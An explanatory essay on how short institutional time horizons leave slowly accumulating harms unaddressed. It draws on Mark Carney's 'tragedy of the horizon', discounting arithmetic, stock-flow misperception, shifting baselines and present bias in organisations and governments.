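# Short institutional time horizons and slowly accumulating harms

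## What is the mismatch, and how did Mark Carney describe it?

Some harms build up over decades, while the people who could prevent them answer for their work over much shorter periods. A government faces voters every few years, many listed companies report their earnings every quarter, and a central bank manages inflation over two or three years. So a problem can be well understood and cheap to fix early, yet still get little attention from those who could fix it. In 2015 Mark Carney, then Governor of the Bank of England and later prime minister of Canada, called the climate version of this mismatch "the tragedy of the horizon". Some AI researchers now worry about a process that may follow the same pattern. They call it gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

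### Four terms

A *time horizon* is how far ahead consequences still count in an actor's decision. A tenant whose lease ends next summer will pay to stop a draught, but not for a new boiler that takes ten years to pay for itself. Institutions have time horizons too. In *A Transition in Thinking and Action* (2018), Carney reported that the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, had surveyed banks that made up about 90% of the British banking system and found that their planning horizons averaged four years.

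A *slow harm* is damage that builds up from many small additions and shows mostly after the people who caused it have left their posts. For example, a head teacher might put off repairs to the school roof every year. Each delay saves a little money but lets the roof rot a little more, and the ceiling collapses two head teachers later.

A *discount rate* is the yearly percentage by which a future cost or benefit is marked down. Someone who values £100 today and £103.50 in a year equally has a discount rate of 3.5%. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's guidance on assessing public projects, uses the same rate, after inflation. To find what a future sum is worth today, officials divide it by 1.035 once for each year. A pound of benefit thirty years away counts as about 36p. The rate drops to 3% after year 30, and a pound fifty years away counts as about 20p.

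Impatience accounts for only a small part of the 3.5% discount rate. HM Treasury builds the rate from 0.5% for society's preference for having things sooner, 1% for the risk of a catastrophe that upsets the whole calculation, and 2% because people will probably be richer later and an extra pound will mean less to them. The independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommended 3%, and the Treasury announced ahead of its October 2026 budget that it will cut the rate to that level, as WDEZ reported.

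Discounting differs from having a short horizon because a discount rate gradually reduces the weight given to future effects, whereas a horizon excludes everything after a set date. British appraisals use both, as HM Treasury has limited these calculations to 125 years since 2018. At current rates, a pound of benefit in year 125 counts for a little under 3p, and a benefit in year 126 is not counted at all.

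An *externality* is a cost that falls on someone other than the actor who causes it. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, describes externalities as effects on people not directly involved in a transaction. *Market successes and failures*, from the textbook CORE Econ, gives the example of students who make noise in the street late at night. The residents lose sleep, and the students do not bear that cost. The harm is immediate, so a longer time horizon would not change the students' behavior.

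### The argument at Lloyd's

Carney used the phrase "tragedy of horizons" at a World Bank seminar in October 2014. He made the full argument in *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon* (Carney, 2015), a speech he gave at a dinner at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, on 29 September 2015, ten weeks before the Paris climate summit. He spoke both for the Bank of England and as chairman of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 economies.

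Carney's listeners already accepted that the climate was changing. Since the 1980s, the number of registered weather-related losses had tripled, and their annual cost to insurers, adjusted for inflation, had risen from around $10 billion to around $50 billion. He asked why, given this, there was not more action.

Carney argued that the catastrophic damage from climate change lies beyond the horizon of most of those who could prevent it. It lies beyond the political cycle and the business cycle, and he cited surveys in which few business leaders named climate change as a pressing near-term risk. It also lies beyond the horizon of technocratic bodies such as central banks. This is more surprising, since governments make central banks independent partly so that they can look past the next election, but a central bank can only pursue its mandate. Carney put the horizon of monetary policy at two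 to three years and that of financial stability at about a decade, the outer edge of the credit cycle in which lending expands and contracts. He added in a footnote that credit ratings typically cover only the next three to five years. The damage falls on future generations, and the present one has "no direct incentive to fix" it.

Action cannot safely wait until the damage is visible, because warming depends on cumulative emissions rather than those of any one year. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than a century. Any limit on temperature therefore implies a fixed budget of emissions. *Resolving the climate paradox* (Carney, 2016) put that budget at 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from 2011 onwards for a limit of two degrees.

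Under a fixed carbon budget, delay leaves less time to cut emissions. Suppose the budget is 1,000 gigatonnes and the world emits 40 gigatonnes a year until it starts cutting in a straight line to zero. If it starts at once, it has 50 years to reach zero. If it waits ten years, it has used 400 gigatonnes and has 30 years left. If it waits twenty, it has ten years left. Each year of waiting takes two years off the time available for the adjustment, and a faster adjustment costs more. Carney's own figures also moved towards faster cuts. By the time of his BBC Reith Lecture, *From Climate Crisis to Real Prosperity* (Carney, 2020), he estimated that emissions had to fall by at least 8% every year for two decades, this time to limit warming to 1.5 degrees.

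A financial regulator has grounds to act once a threat comes within about ten years, but by then most of the emissions behind it are decades old. Carney concluded that by the time climate change clearly threatens the financial system, the chance to prevent the worst of it may have passed. A year later he called this paradox "the future will be past".

Part of the premise is now out of date. The NGFS, a network of central banks and supervisors, points in its *Conceptual note on short-term climate scenarios* to physical damage and policy effects that already fall within the horizon of monetary policy and bank supervision. Carney's claim still holds because it was about catastrophic damage, but central bankers can no longer treat all climate risk as beyond their horizon.

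### Why not the tragedy of the commons?

Economists already had a standard account of environmental ruin, the tragedy of the commons, in which people use up a shared resource by each following their own interest. In 2015 Carney gave it only two sentences, one of which named property rights and supply management as the solution. He compares the two tragedies more fully in his Reith Lecture, where his example of the commons problem is the Grand Banks fishery off Canada, which overfishing had destroyed by the early 1990s. He attributes such cases to "market failures" and the tragedy of the horizon to "human frailties", above all a fixation on the current news, business and political cycles.

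The tragedy of the commons and the tragedy of the horizon differ in timing. The crews that overfished the Grand Banks lost their own livelihoods within a working lifetime, so a quota or a property right could have served the same people it restrained. When harm builds slowly, restraint largely benefits people other than those who exercise it. The two problems overlap, however, because the atmosphere is also a commons. Carney accepts this and wants to end both tragedies. For the commons problem, he considers private ownership impossible on a global scale and a price on carbon essential. In 2020 that price averaged $3 a tonne worldwide, against the $75 he thought necessary by the end of the decade.

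### Three channels, and the danger of a sudden correction

Carney was responsible for financial stability but not for climate policy, so he had to show how a distant harm could affect banks and insurers. He described three channels through which it could.

*Physical risk* is the damage that events such as floods and storms do to property and trade. Lloyd's had estimated that a 20-centimetre rise in sea level at the tip of Manhattan since the 1950s added 30% to the insured losses from Superstorm Sandy in New York. Insurers can protect themselves for a good while because they write most policies for a year at a time and can raise the price or withdraw, but their customers don't have that protection. Carney said that in some extreme cases in the Caribbean, households could no longer buy private cover, mortgage lending dried up and people abandoned whole neighbourhoods. So even the firms that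 understand the danger best can plan for the short term and leave the long-term risk to others.

*Liability risk* arises if people who have suffered losses seek compensation from those they hold responsible, perhaps decades later. The precedent was asbestos, which insurers expected to cost them $85 billion in the United States alone. Carney thought it premature to draw the analogy too closely, and courts had so far rejected most climate claims.

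*Transition risk* comes from the move to a low-carbon economy. The carbon budget for limiting warming to two degrees was equal to between a fifth and a third of the world's proven reserves of oil, gas and coal. If governments kept to it, most of those reserves could not be burned without expensive carbon-capture technology, and investors would have to revalue the companies that owned them. Fossil-fuel producers and the industries that depended on them accounted for around a third of the world's shares and bonds.

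Of the three, transition risk matters most to the argument because it can arise before the physical effects of climate change do. A new law or a cheap new technology can change a coal mine's value within months, which falls inside even a banker's horizon. An abrupt end to the tragedy of the horizon would also be a financial danger. If investors ignore the harm for years and then all change their minds at once, prices collapse, losses force further sales and credit becomes scarce. Carney called this a climate "Minsky moment", after the economist Hyman Minsky, who studied how long periods of calm in markets end in sudden panic. Carney's example in 2016 was coal. The combined market value of the four largest American producers had fallen by more than 99% since the end of 2010, and three of them had filed for bankruptcy. He plotted the sector's fall against the price of natural gas and Chinese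 policy as well as American regulation, so the case is better evidence of how fast a revaluation can happen than of what climate policy alone can do.

### The remedy, and what Carney left to governments

When decision-makers ignore damage because it is far off, financial markets can help by reflecting its future cost in today's prices. In 2016, about 90% of the value of a typical German utility's 30-year bond came from payments more than five years away. If buyers learn that those payments are in doubt, they will pay less for the bond now, and the lower price immediately affects even a chief executive who expects to leave in three years.

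Carney proposed three tools to that end, chiefly disclosure. Nearly 400 schemes for reporting climate information already existed, too many and too inconsistent to be of much use. He suggested that an industry-led task force write a single voluntary standard covering both a company's present emissions and its plans for a net-zero world. Carbon Tracker's *Carney’s tragedy of the horizon and how to break it* judges that this remedy proved insufficient. Governments could also add a carbon price corridor, an indicative minimum and maximum price that rises over time until it covers the full cost of the externality. Stress tests, in which a firm works out how it would fare under severe but plausible conditions, could show which businesses would suffer and how badly.

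Carney was firm that deciding whether to hold warming to two degrees, and by what policies, was a job for elected governments and not for him. He also rejected favouring green lending through the rules on how much capital banks and insurers must hold, arguing that those rules exist to protect financial stability and do harm when officials use them for other purposes. This restraint is proper in an unelected official, but it leaves a gap in his plan. Investors will only price in a future carbon policy that they believe in, as Carney acknowledged. That policy has to come from governments, whose political cycle he listed among the horizons that are too short.

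### Seeing, valuing and bearing

The phrase "tragedy of the horizon" covers three separate claims about why people fail to act: they do not see the harm, they give it little weight, or they will not bear it themselves. For example, three head teachers might each leave a rotting school roof unrepaired for a different reason, and an outsider could not tell which reason applied by looking at the school. The first has never been up in the loft and does not know about the rot. The second has read the surveyor's report but cares more about new computers this year than about a dry building in ten years. The third would fix the roof tomorrow if she would have to pay for the collapse, but she will be working elsewhere by then.

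The case for disclosure rests on the first claim. Investors could not see which companies stood to lose from climate change, or how much. This gap is real but narrower than ignorance of climate change itself, which the claim cannot mean, given how Carney's speech began. Even at the World Bank in 2014, the complaint was about inadequate responses to dangers already known to be great, according to Integrated Reporting's *Carney* (2014), a notice from a body that promotes fuller company reports.

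Carney made the second claim most plainly in a later lecture, *The Philosophy and Practice of Tackling Climate Change* (2024), where he said "We are irrationally impatient" and attributed the tragedy to human nature. How much of the problem impatience explains is open to question. For projects that run beyond fifty years, HM Treasury officials must do a second calculation that removes pure impatience from the discount rate. This raises the present value of a pound fifty years away from about 20p to about 25p, so most of the discount remains. But this is a rule for appraising projects, and a minister or a chief executive may be far more impatient than the Treasury's formula implies.

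The phrase "no direct incentive to fix" belongs to the third claim. Someone with perfect foresight and no impatience may leave a harm unaddressed if it will fall on other people. The example of the noisy students shows that the harm need not be far in the future. The legal scholar Mark Roe has similarly objected that much of what is called short-termism is really a matter of who bears the harm.

Failing to see a harm and not having to bear it are different problems that need different remedies. Better information helps people who cannot see the harm, but not those who see it and expect others to pay for it. They have to face the cost themselves, through a carbon price or legal liability. Carney's 2015 diagnosis was mostly that decision-makers would not bear the harm, but the tools available to a central banker, disclosure and stress tests, mostly help people see it.

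## Why do slow harms draw little response even when the forecast is accepted?

A government can fully accept a forecast and still do almost nothing about it, partly because preventing a slow harm costs money now, while the damage it avoids may be decades away. Another reason is that people misjudge how quantities build up and soon get used to conditions that worsen a little each year.

### Why the damage comes late

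Slow harms usually involve a stock and its flows. A *stock* is the amount of something at a given moment, such as the water in a bath, and a *flow* is the rate at which it enters or leaves. The Grantham Research Institute's *Why does climate change get described as a stock-flow problem?* (2022) applies this picture to the climate. The water stands for the greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, the running taps for emissions, and a slow drain for the oceans and plants that absorb the gas. The bath keeps filling as long as water enters faster than it drains.

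A small cut in emissions doesn't stop carbon dioxide from building up in the atmosphere. Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing how and knowing when*, put annual emissions at about 36 billion tonnes and natural uptake at about 18 billion. If both stayed there, the atmosphere would gain 18 billion tonnes every year even though emissions had stopped growing. If emissions fell by a quarter, to 27 billion, and uptake held steady, it would still gain 9 billion. The level stops rising only when emissions fall to the rate of uptake. For the same reason, a government that halves its budget deficit still adds to its debt.

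The damage lags behind the stock of greenhouse gas because the planet takes time to warm after the gas has built up. This delay would matter less if people could undo the damage once they saw it, but each tonne of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels raises the concentration in the air for thousands of years, as Sterner and colleagues note. Slow harms vary in how reversible they are, from a collapsed school roof, which can be replaced at a price, to the extinction of a species, which is permanent. The harder a harm is to reverse, the more waiting for proof resembles a decision to accept it.

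### A worked example

Suppose chemicals from a country's factories are seeping towards its groundwater. Keeping them out costs £10 million a year. Each year in which the government does not pay adds £1 million to the annual damage, starting twenty years later and lasting until year 50. Everyone accepts these figures.

A government that pays for prevention throughout a four-year term spends £40 million and avoids no damage during that term, because neglect in year 1 does no harm before year 21. Over fifty years, the same spending avoids £114 million of damage. The first year's payment avoids £1 million of damage a year for 30 years, the second for 29, the third for 28 and the fourth for 27.

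The answer depends on how the government counts. The figures below are in millions of pounds, and each payment and each year's damage falls at the end of the year.

| Years counted | Discount rate | Cost of prevention | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 40 | 0 |
| 50 | none | 40 | 114 |
| 50 | 3% | 37.2 | 40.2 |
| 50 | 12% | 30.4 | 2.8 |

The top row shows truncation at a four-year horizon. This government does not discount within its four years, so impatience does not explain the zero. It would still count no avoided damage with a horizon of ten or even twenty years, so a reform that gave officials one or two more years in post would do nothing for a harm like this one. Without discounting, the horizon has to reach year 32 before the benefits exceed the £40 million cost.

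Discounting future damage at a high enough rate has almost the same effect as ignoring it. At 3%, £1 million of damage in year 21 counts as about £538,000, and prevention is just worth its cost. At 12%, it counts as about £93,000, and the avoided damage is worth less than a tenth of what prevention costs. A government that looks fifty years ahead but discounts at 12% will therefore make the same choice as one that looks only to the end of its term.

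Small changes in the discount rate can also change a close result. At the British Treasury's current rates, which start at 3.5%, the avoided damage is worth about £35.1 million and prevention costs £36.7 million, so the policy narrowly fails the cost-benefit test, but it passes at a constant 3%.

Stopping the count at year 50 leaves out any later damage. If the groundwater never recovered, that damage would add about £30 million to the benefits of prevention at a 3% discount rate, but only about £0.1 million at 12%. Irreversibility is therefore a strong argument for prevention only to decision-makers who discount the future lightly.

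The example leaves out any credit voters might give for prevention. It also uses constant discount rates, which rule out time inconsistency, where people drop a plan when the time comes to act.

Suppose that one government after another waits for the damage to appear. In year 21 the damage is £1 million, a tenth of what prevention costs, so anyone who compares the two figures for that year will still think prevention is a poor bargain. The annual damage first exceeds £10 million in year 31. Even if the government starts paying for prevention then, the previous thirty years of neglect will raise the damage to £30 million a year by year 50.

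### Do people understand accumulation?

Waiting seems much safer to someone who thinks the harm will stop growing as soon as the emissions do. *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007) tried to explain why most Americans in opinion surveys considered climate change a serious risk, yet thought deep cuts in emissions could wait until there was more evidence of harm. The researchers suspected that people did not understand how stocks, such as the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, behave.

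They tested this on 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students saw a graph in which carbon dioxide in the air rises and then levels off, along with recent figures for emissions and natural removal. They had to sketch the future emissions and removal that would produce that result. According to Sterner and colleagues, 84% gave answers that violated the conservation of matter, because they expected the level to stabilise while emissions still exceeded removal. *Experience in a Climate Microworld* describes a simpler test, also on MIT graduate students, in which fewer than half could correctly sketch the water level in a bath from graphs of the inflow and outflow.

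People often wrongly assume that if the graph of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere levels off, the graph of emissions must have the same shape. People who reason this way believe that holding emissions steady would fix the problem almost at once, so they see little danger in delaying action. Sterman and Booth Sweeney concluded that low support for climate policy may owe more to such misconceptions than to high discount rates or doubts about the risk. If this bold claim is right, better teaching might do more to reduce slow harms than any change to institutions' time horizons.

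Later evidence gives reason to doubt it. Sterner and colleagues gave a similar graph task to 214 people on a free online course about sustainability, and only 21% chose the correct answer. They then asked some participants directly how emissions and uptake must relate for the level to stabilise, and 54% answered correctly. Of those asked the same question about a bath, 70% did. Many people evidently knew the principle but did not realise that it applied to the graph. Reading an explanation helped little, if at all. Among participants who read one, the share who got the graph task right rose from 22% to 30%, a difference small enough to be chance.

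The same study also weakens the case that misunderstanding accumulation lowers support for climate policy. Of the 167 participants who answered a question about climate policy, 93% wanted strong action immediately, though most of the group had failed the graph task. The participants had signed up for a course on sustainability, so they were hardly typical of the public, but their answers show that people can misunderstand accumulation and still want strong action.

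An explanation seems to help more when people have to act on it. In *Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation*, Sewell, Rayner and colleagues (2017) asked participants to at least double the size of a simulated economy over more than two hundred turns, setting a growth target on each turn. Growth produced emissions, which raised the temperature after a delay, and warming slowed growth. High targets expanded the economy at first but shrank it later, and by the time the harm appeared, even a drastic change in targets might be too late. Participants who had learned beforehand how growth, emissions and temperature affected one another came close to the best possible strategy and avoided dangerous warming. Unlike most ministers, though, they stayed in charge for the whole simulation and faced the later effects of their decisions.

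### How the idea of normal shifts

People judge whether conditions are bad by comparing them with what they consider normal, and that standard can change. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named this problem "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural state of the sea, and so underestimated how far stocks had already declined.

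People's standard for what is normal can shift much faster than one generation replaces another. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted the posts about the weather in each county and week, and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same place and time of year. Unusual temperatures drew more comment at first, but after about five years in a row of unusual cold, people no longer remarked on it. Unusual heat in humid places seemed to lose its novelty even sooner, though the researchers had less data on it. They estimate that people base their idea of normal weather on what they experienced between two and eight years earlier.

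Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped talking about the weather because they had adapted to it. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures still worsened that mood after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped remarking on the conditions but were no happier in them. The researchers call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the untrue story that a frog in slowly heating water will not jump out.

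They then applied their estimate to climate projections that assume very high emissions. The century's warming is very large relative to a fixed baseline, but the average year is only slightly warmer than people would by then have come to expect, and 26% of years are cooler.

This projection is the weakest part of the study, because it assumes that people will adjust at the same pace to temperatures far beyond any in the data. Tweets also show what people find worth mentioning rather than what they believe or will vote for. Still, the evidence that people stop remarking on worsening weather is strong, and that alone is an obstacle to action on slow harms. A baseline of two to eight years is about as long as one or two terms of office, so a minister who compares conditions with those on her first day may find little has changed.

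Experts face a similar problem when they choose a baseline. *Decoding climate anomalies* uses the heatwave of August 2003 as an example. The heat looks extreme against a thirty-year average, but most decision-makers would probably not call it extreme if they compared it with the hot, dry years from 2018 to 2022. Unlike someone relying on memory, an analyst can write down a fixed baseline and keep using it.

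### Why slow harms lack a triggering event

Political scientists have found that policy tends to advance in "windows of opportunity", short periods when, among other things, the public is paying attention. A flood or a bank failure can open one, but a slow harm has no single day that draws attention in the same way. In the groundwater example, if no government ever pays, the damage rises from £5 million in year 25 to £6 million in year 26, and no newspaper will make that increase its lead story. Moore and colleagues warn that the windows for climate policy may be short when each new extreme soon seems ordinary.

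A slow harm can produce sudden events, but these do not reliably change minds. *Perceptions of Climate Change, Sea Level Rise, and Possible Consequences* compares surveys in New Jersey from 2012 and 2014. Its authors expected higher ratings in 2014 because Superstorm Sandy had devastated the state, but some ratings were higher and others lower. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, which had 1,605 respondents, found that people who had lived through more record-breaking days were slightly more likely to think the year's heat was worse than in the past, but those days had no significant effect on whether they believed in climate change.

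### When people do notice gradual change

People notice some gradual trends without any disaster. In *Awareness of Environmental Change, Climate Variability, and Their Role*, 79.5% of respondents in two cities in southern Ghana said that temperatures had been rising over the years. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people's sense of normal simply resets every few years. Part of the explanation may be that people answering a survey have to think back over decades, which they rarely do in daily life. Many respondents also linked the trend to particular years. In one of the cities, just over half named 1983, some three decades earlier, as a year of extreme heat.

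A trend is also easier to see when it crosses a threshold that matters in daily life. *Informing the Boiling Frog* recounts how Grace Liu, a student, found that long-term residents of Princeton, New Jersey, felt the loss of skating on the local lake, which had stopped freezing over. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested whether a yes-or-no record, such as whether a lake froze each winter, makes a slow change more striking.

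Researchers told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. Half then saw a graph of winter temperatures over about eighty years, and half saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the data so that both trends were equally strong. On a scale from 1 to 10, the temperature group rated the impact of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average and the lake group at 7.5, as Hewitt reported in *How to break through climate apathy*. Among 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), which psychologists would call small to moderate. Data from real lakes gave a similar result, with ratings of 6.7 for the temperature group and 7.8 for the lake group, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*.

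A follow-up with 398 people suggests why. When asked whether the pattern changed noticeably at some point, 73% of those who saw the lake data said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The underlying trend was gradual in both cases. But a run of frozen winters followed by a run of open water looks like a sudden change, and this illusion gives a slow harm something close to a triggering event. The loss of skating may also have moved people more than a temperature scale did.

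The effect is useful but easy to overstate. People who saw the temperature graph still rated the impact at 6.6 out of 10, so they were not indifferent to gradual data. Both groups also saw eighty years on a single page, which gave them a fixed baseline that people lack when they live through the change one winter at a time. The experiments measured impressions right after people saw a graph, and the researchers leave the question of whether such graphs lead to action to future work.

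People can also create events that draw attention to a slow harm when no natural event does. *Talking about Climate Change and Global Warming* links growing public use of the term "climate change" to publicity around a documentary, a scientific report and a Nobel Prize. The only evidence for this link is that the timing matched, and using a term does not show support for a policy. But the publication of a report gives journalists a reason to cover a slow harm even in a year without unusual weather.

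## How does hyperbolic discounting arise in an organisation?

Unlike the governments in the groundwater example, real organisations sometimes agree to deal with a slow harm, set a start date a year or two away, and then postpone the work when the date arrives. Psychologists and economists explain similar behaviour in people with hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a future outcome falls steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. An organisation can behave the same way even if none of its members discounts hyperbolically.

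### A plan that never starts

A discount function, D(t), gives the value today of one unit of benefit t years away. Three versions matter here.

- *Exponential*: D(t) = 1/(1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. Each extra year of delay takes off the same percentage. Economists often write this as δ^t, with δ = 1/(1 + r).
- *Hyperbolic*: D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. If k is 0.1, a person wants a 10% larger reward to wait from now until next year, but only a 1.7% larger one to wait from year 50 to year 51.
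- *Quasi-hyperbolic*, or *beta-delta*: D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδ^t for every later year, with β below 1. Anything that is not immediate loses a fixed share of its value at once, and after that the discount rate is constant.

Suppose an agency has a β of 0.6 and a δ of 1, so it marks down everything in the future by 40%, however far off it is. It can pay £10 million next year to avoid £15 million of damage decades later. Today both sums lie in the future, so the plan is worth 0.6 × 15 − 0.6 × 10, or +£3 million, and the agency approves it. A year later the payment is due immediately and counts in full, so the plan is worth 0.6 × 15 − 10, or −£1 million, and the agency postpones it. Paying the following year still looks worth +£3 million, so the agency sets a new date. It can repeat this for decades, even though it intends to pay each time it sets a date.

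An exponential discounter can't fall into this loop. Viewed from a year ahead, a plan's cost and benefit shrink by the same factor, so a plan that looks worthwhile in advance still looks worthwhile on the day. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* showed that hyperbolic consumers have a motive to restrict their own future choices, for instance by keeping savings in an asset that takes time to sell. Commitment devices in government serve a similar purpose.

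### Patient and impatient members

Suppose a board has two members who both discount exponentially, one at 1% a year and the other at 10%, and it decides by averaging their valuations. The last column below averages their rates, weighting each rate by what £1 at that date is worth today to the member who holds it.

| Years away | £1 at a 1% rate | £1 at a 10% rate | Board's discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
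| 0 | £1.00 | £1.00 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 91p | 39p | 3.7% |
| 20 | 82p | 15p | 2.4% |
| 50 | 61p | 0.9p | 1.1% |

The board's discount rate falls as the delay grows because the impatient member loses influence. Both members influence the board's choices over short delays, but the impatient member barely cares about anything fifty years away, so comparisons between distant dates depend almost entirely on the patient member.

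This can make the board reverse itself. Suppose it considers paying £10 million in ten years' time for a benefit of £20 million thirty years after that. Today it values the cost at £6.5 million and the benefit at £6.9 million, so it approves. Ten years later, if the members still have equal say, the cost is £10 million and the benefit is worth £8 million, so the board refuses, even though the patient member was in favour both times and the impatient one against.

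Averaging has only a weak effect over short periods, though. If the board plans only one year ahead, it reverses itself only when the benefit lies between about £24.1 million and £25 million, whereas a β of 0.6 and a δ of 1 produce a reversal for any benefit between £10 million and £16.7 million. Averaging can overturn plans made long in advance, but it does not easily explain an agency that puts off the same job every year.

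In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman applied the same arithmetic to a survey of 2,160 economists about the proper discount rate. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%, according to *Discounting Disentangled* (2017). Weitzman found that even if each economist believes in a constant rate, their disagreement makes society's effective rate decline significantly over time. The British Treasury's rate follows the same general pattern, dropping after year 30.

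*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) studies groups whose members differ in patience, unlike Weitzman's economists, who disagreed about which discount rate to use in a calculation. In its simplest example, two people choose between 10 units of satisfaction today and 15 tomorrow. One multiplies tomorrow's satisfaction by 0.5 and the other by 0.8. Together they value the 15 units at 19.5 and the 10 units at 20, so they take the 10. If both options are pushed back a day, the 15 units are worth 13.35 and the 10 units 13, so they prefer to wait. If a large group's daily discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight its members give to satisfaction t days away is exactly 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbolic formula with k equal to 1.

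Jackson and Yariv also proved that cleverer ways of combining preferences don't remove the problem. They assumed that members discount exponentially at different rates and judge one common stream of outcomes. They required the group to follow its members whenever they all agree, and its valuation to change smoothly as outcomes change. Under those conditions, the group can be time consistent only if it follows one member's preferences and ignores everyone who differs. Majority voting doesn't help, because it can produce a cycle in which plan A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

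Jackson and Yariv then tested the idea in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014). Each participant acted as a "social planner" and chose payments for other people who differed in how heavily they discounted the future. Three quarters of the planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. Because the choices affected only other people, the planners' eagerness for their own rewards can't explain the result. About a third acted as if maximising everyone's total satisfaction, and the rest also considered how evenly it was shared.

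The theorem depends on a strict definition of consistency. Millner and Heal pointed out in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (2016) that Jackson and Yariv implicitly require a group to rank future outcomes the same way whatever the date. For the two-member board, this means that neither member's influence ever changes. But a group can also keep to its plans if influence shifts towards its patient members at the right speed. On the board, the patient member's share would have to grow from 50% to about 70% after ten years and 99% after fifty. With a 70% share, the board would value the £20 million benefit at £10.7 million when the payment fell due, and would go ahead.

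Millner and Heal give an example that makes this rule look fairer, though it sounds odd for a board. Identical twins, Ada and Bertha, inherit equal shares of a fortune at sixty. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who divided the remainder equally ten years later would be taking Bertha's savings to pay for Ada's spending. Millner and Heal therefore see little reason to reset everyone's influence at each date when the group is fixed. They think resetting is more realistic when one group succeeds another, as generations do. Most institutions that deal with slow harms are in this position, since the people who made the plan have usually left before it is due.

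### When the other side may be in office

In governments, the successors may also want different things. Economists have studied this mainly through public debt. In a 1990 model by Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, two parties that prefer different kinds of public spending compete for office. The party in power borrows more than it would if it were sure of staying, because its opponents may have to cut their own programmes to repay the debt. In a related 1989 model by Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson, the parties disagree about how much to spend. A conservative government that expects a free-spending successor may run up debt to leave it less money.

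This produces present bias. Suppose a party has an even chance of being in office in any later year, and considers £1 spent by its opponents to be worth only 20p. Then £1 in any future budget, whether next year's or one thirty years away, is worth 0.5 × £1 + 0.5 × 20p, or 60p, to the party today. The party therefore behaves as if it had a β of 0.6 and a δ of 1, though nobody in it is impatient.

The earlier example now applies to a whole political system. Prevention that starts this year takes £10 million from the ruling party's programmes. If it starts next year, the money may well come from the opponents' programmes, so the expected loss is only £6 million. Both parties can support a law that starts prevention next year, but whichever wins office will then want to postpone it.

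This depends on what the parties disagree about. If prevention saves the government money, each party discounts the saving because its opponents may get to spend it. But if prevention saves lives, and both parties value those lives equally whoever governs, the £15 million benefit counts in full. Paying this year is then worth +£5 million to the ruling party, so it would rather pay now than see the plan dropped. It would still prefer to start next year, which looks worth +£9 million, but only if it trusts the next government not to delay again. Turnover should therefore do most harm where politics is polarised and prevention's benefits are financial.

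Fear of losing one's job doesn't always cause reversals either. An official who has a one-in-five chance of leaving for good each year, and cares about nothing that happens afterwards, discounts the future at a constant 25% a year. She will badly neglect slow harms, but she won't plan to tackle them next year and then change her mind.

### The maintenance trap

In a factory or a public agency, work that helps now and work that helps later often require the same staff. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, tried to explain why companies struggle to sustain improvement programmes. A manager who is short of output can push people to work harder, which helps this week, or free some of their time to maintain machines and remove the causes of defects, which helps months later but lowers output in the meantime.

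A crew with 100 hours a week might spend 60 on breakdowns and 40 on maintenance. After a bad month, the manager moves 20 hours from maintenance to production. Output rises, and the machines don't fail straight away, so the decision looks like a success. Some months later, breakdowns take up 80 hours a week, which leaves only 20 for maintenance even if the manager wants to restore the original 40. Breakdowns keep increasing and take still more time from the maintenance that would prevent them. Repenning and Sterman call this a "capability trap". They argue that managers caught in it tend to blame staff for being lazy or careless, and respond with more pressure.

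The way organisations give credit makes the trap harder to leave. Everyone can see when a technician repairs a broken machine, but if a machine never breaks down, the manager can't easily tell whether the technician maintained it well or was lucky. People who want promotion therefore have a strong incentive to become good at handling emergencies.

A company in this position always means to restore maintenance next quarter, once the backlog is clear, so from outside it looks like a hyperbolic discounter. It need not be time inconsistent, though, because by next quarter the backlog has grown and the manager faces a different decision from the one she planned for. The trap can arise without any disagreement about patience or change of government, which probably makes it the most common of these mechanisms, although it fits the formula least closely. It also gets worse with delay, whereas the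 agency that put off its £10 million payment could still buy the same benefit the next year.

### Evidence from companies

Field research on companies has mostly measured how heavily they discount the future. A company's *hurdle rate* is the minimum yearly return managers require before they approve a project. Poterba and Summers (1995), in *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, questioned chief executives of America's thousand largest firms in autumn 1990. The average hurdle rate was 12.2% after inflation, which is about the rate at which prevention failed so badly in the groundwater example. Shareholders had earned distinctly less than that on average over the previous half-century, and lenders much less.

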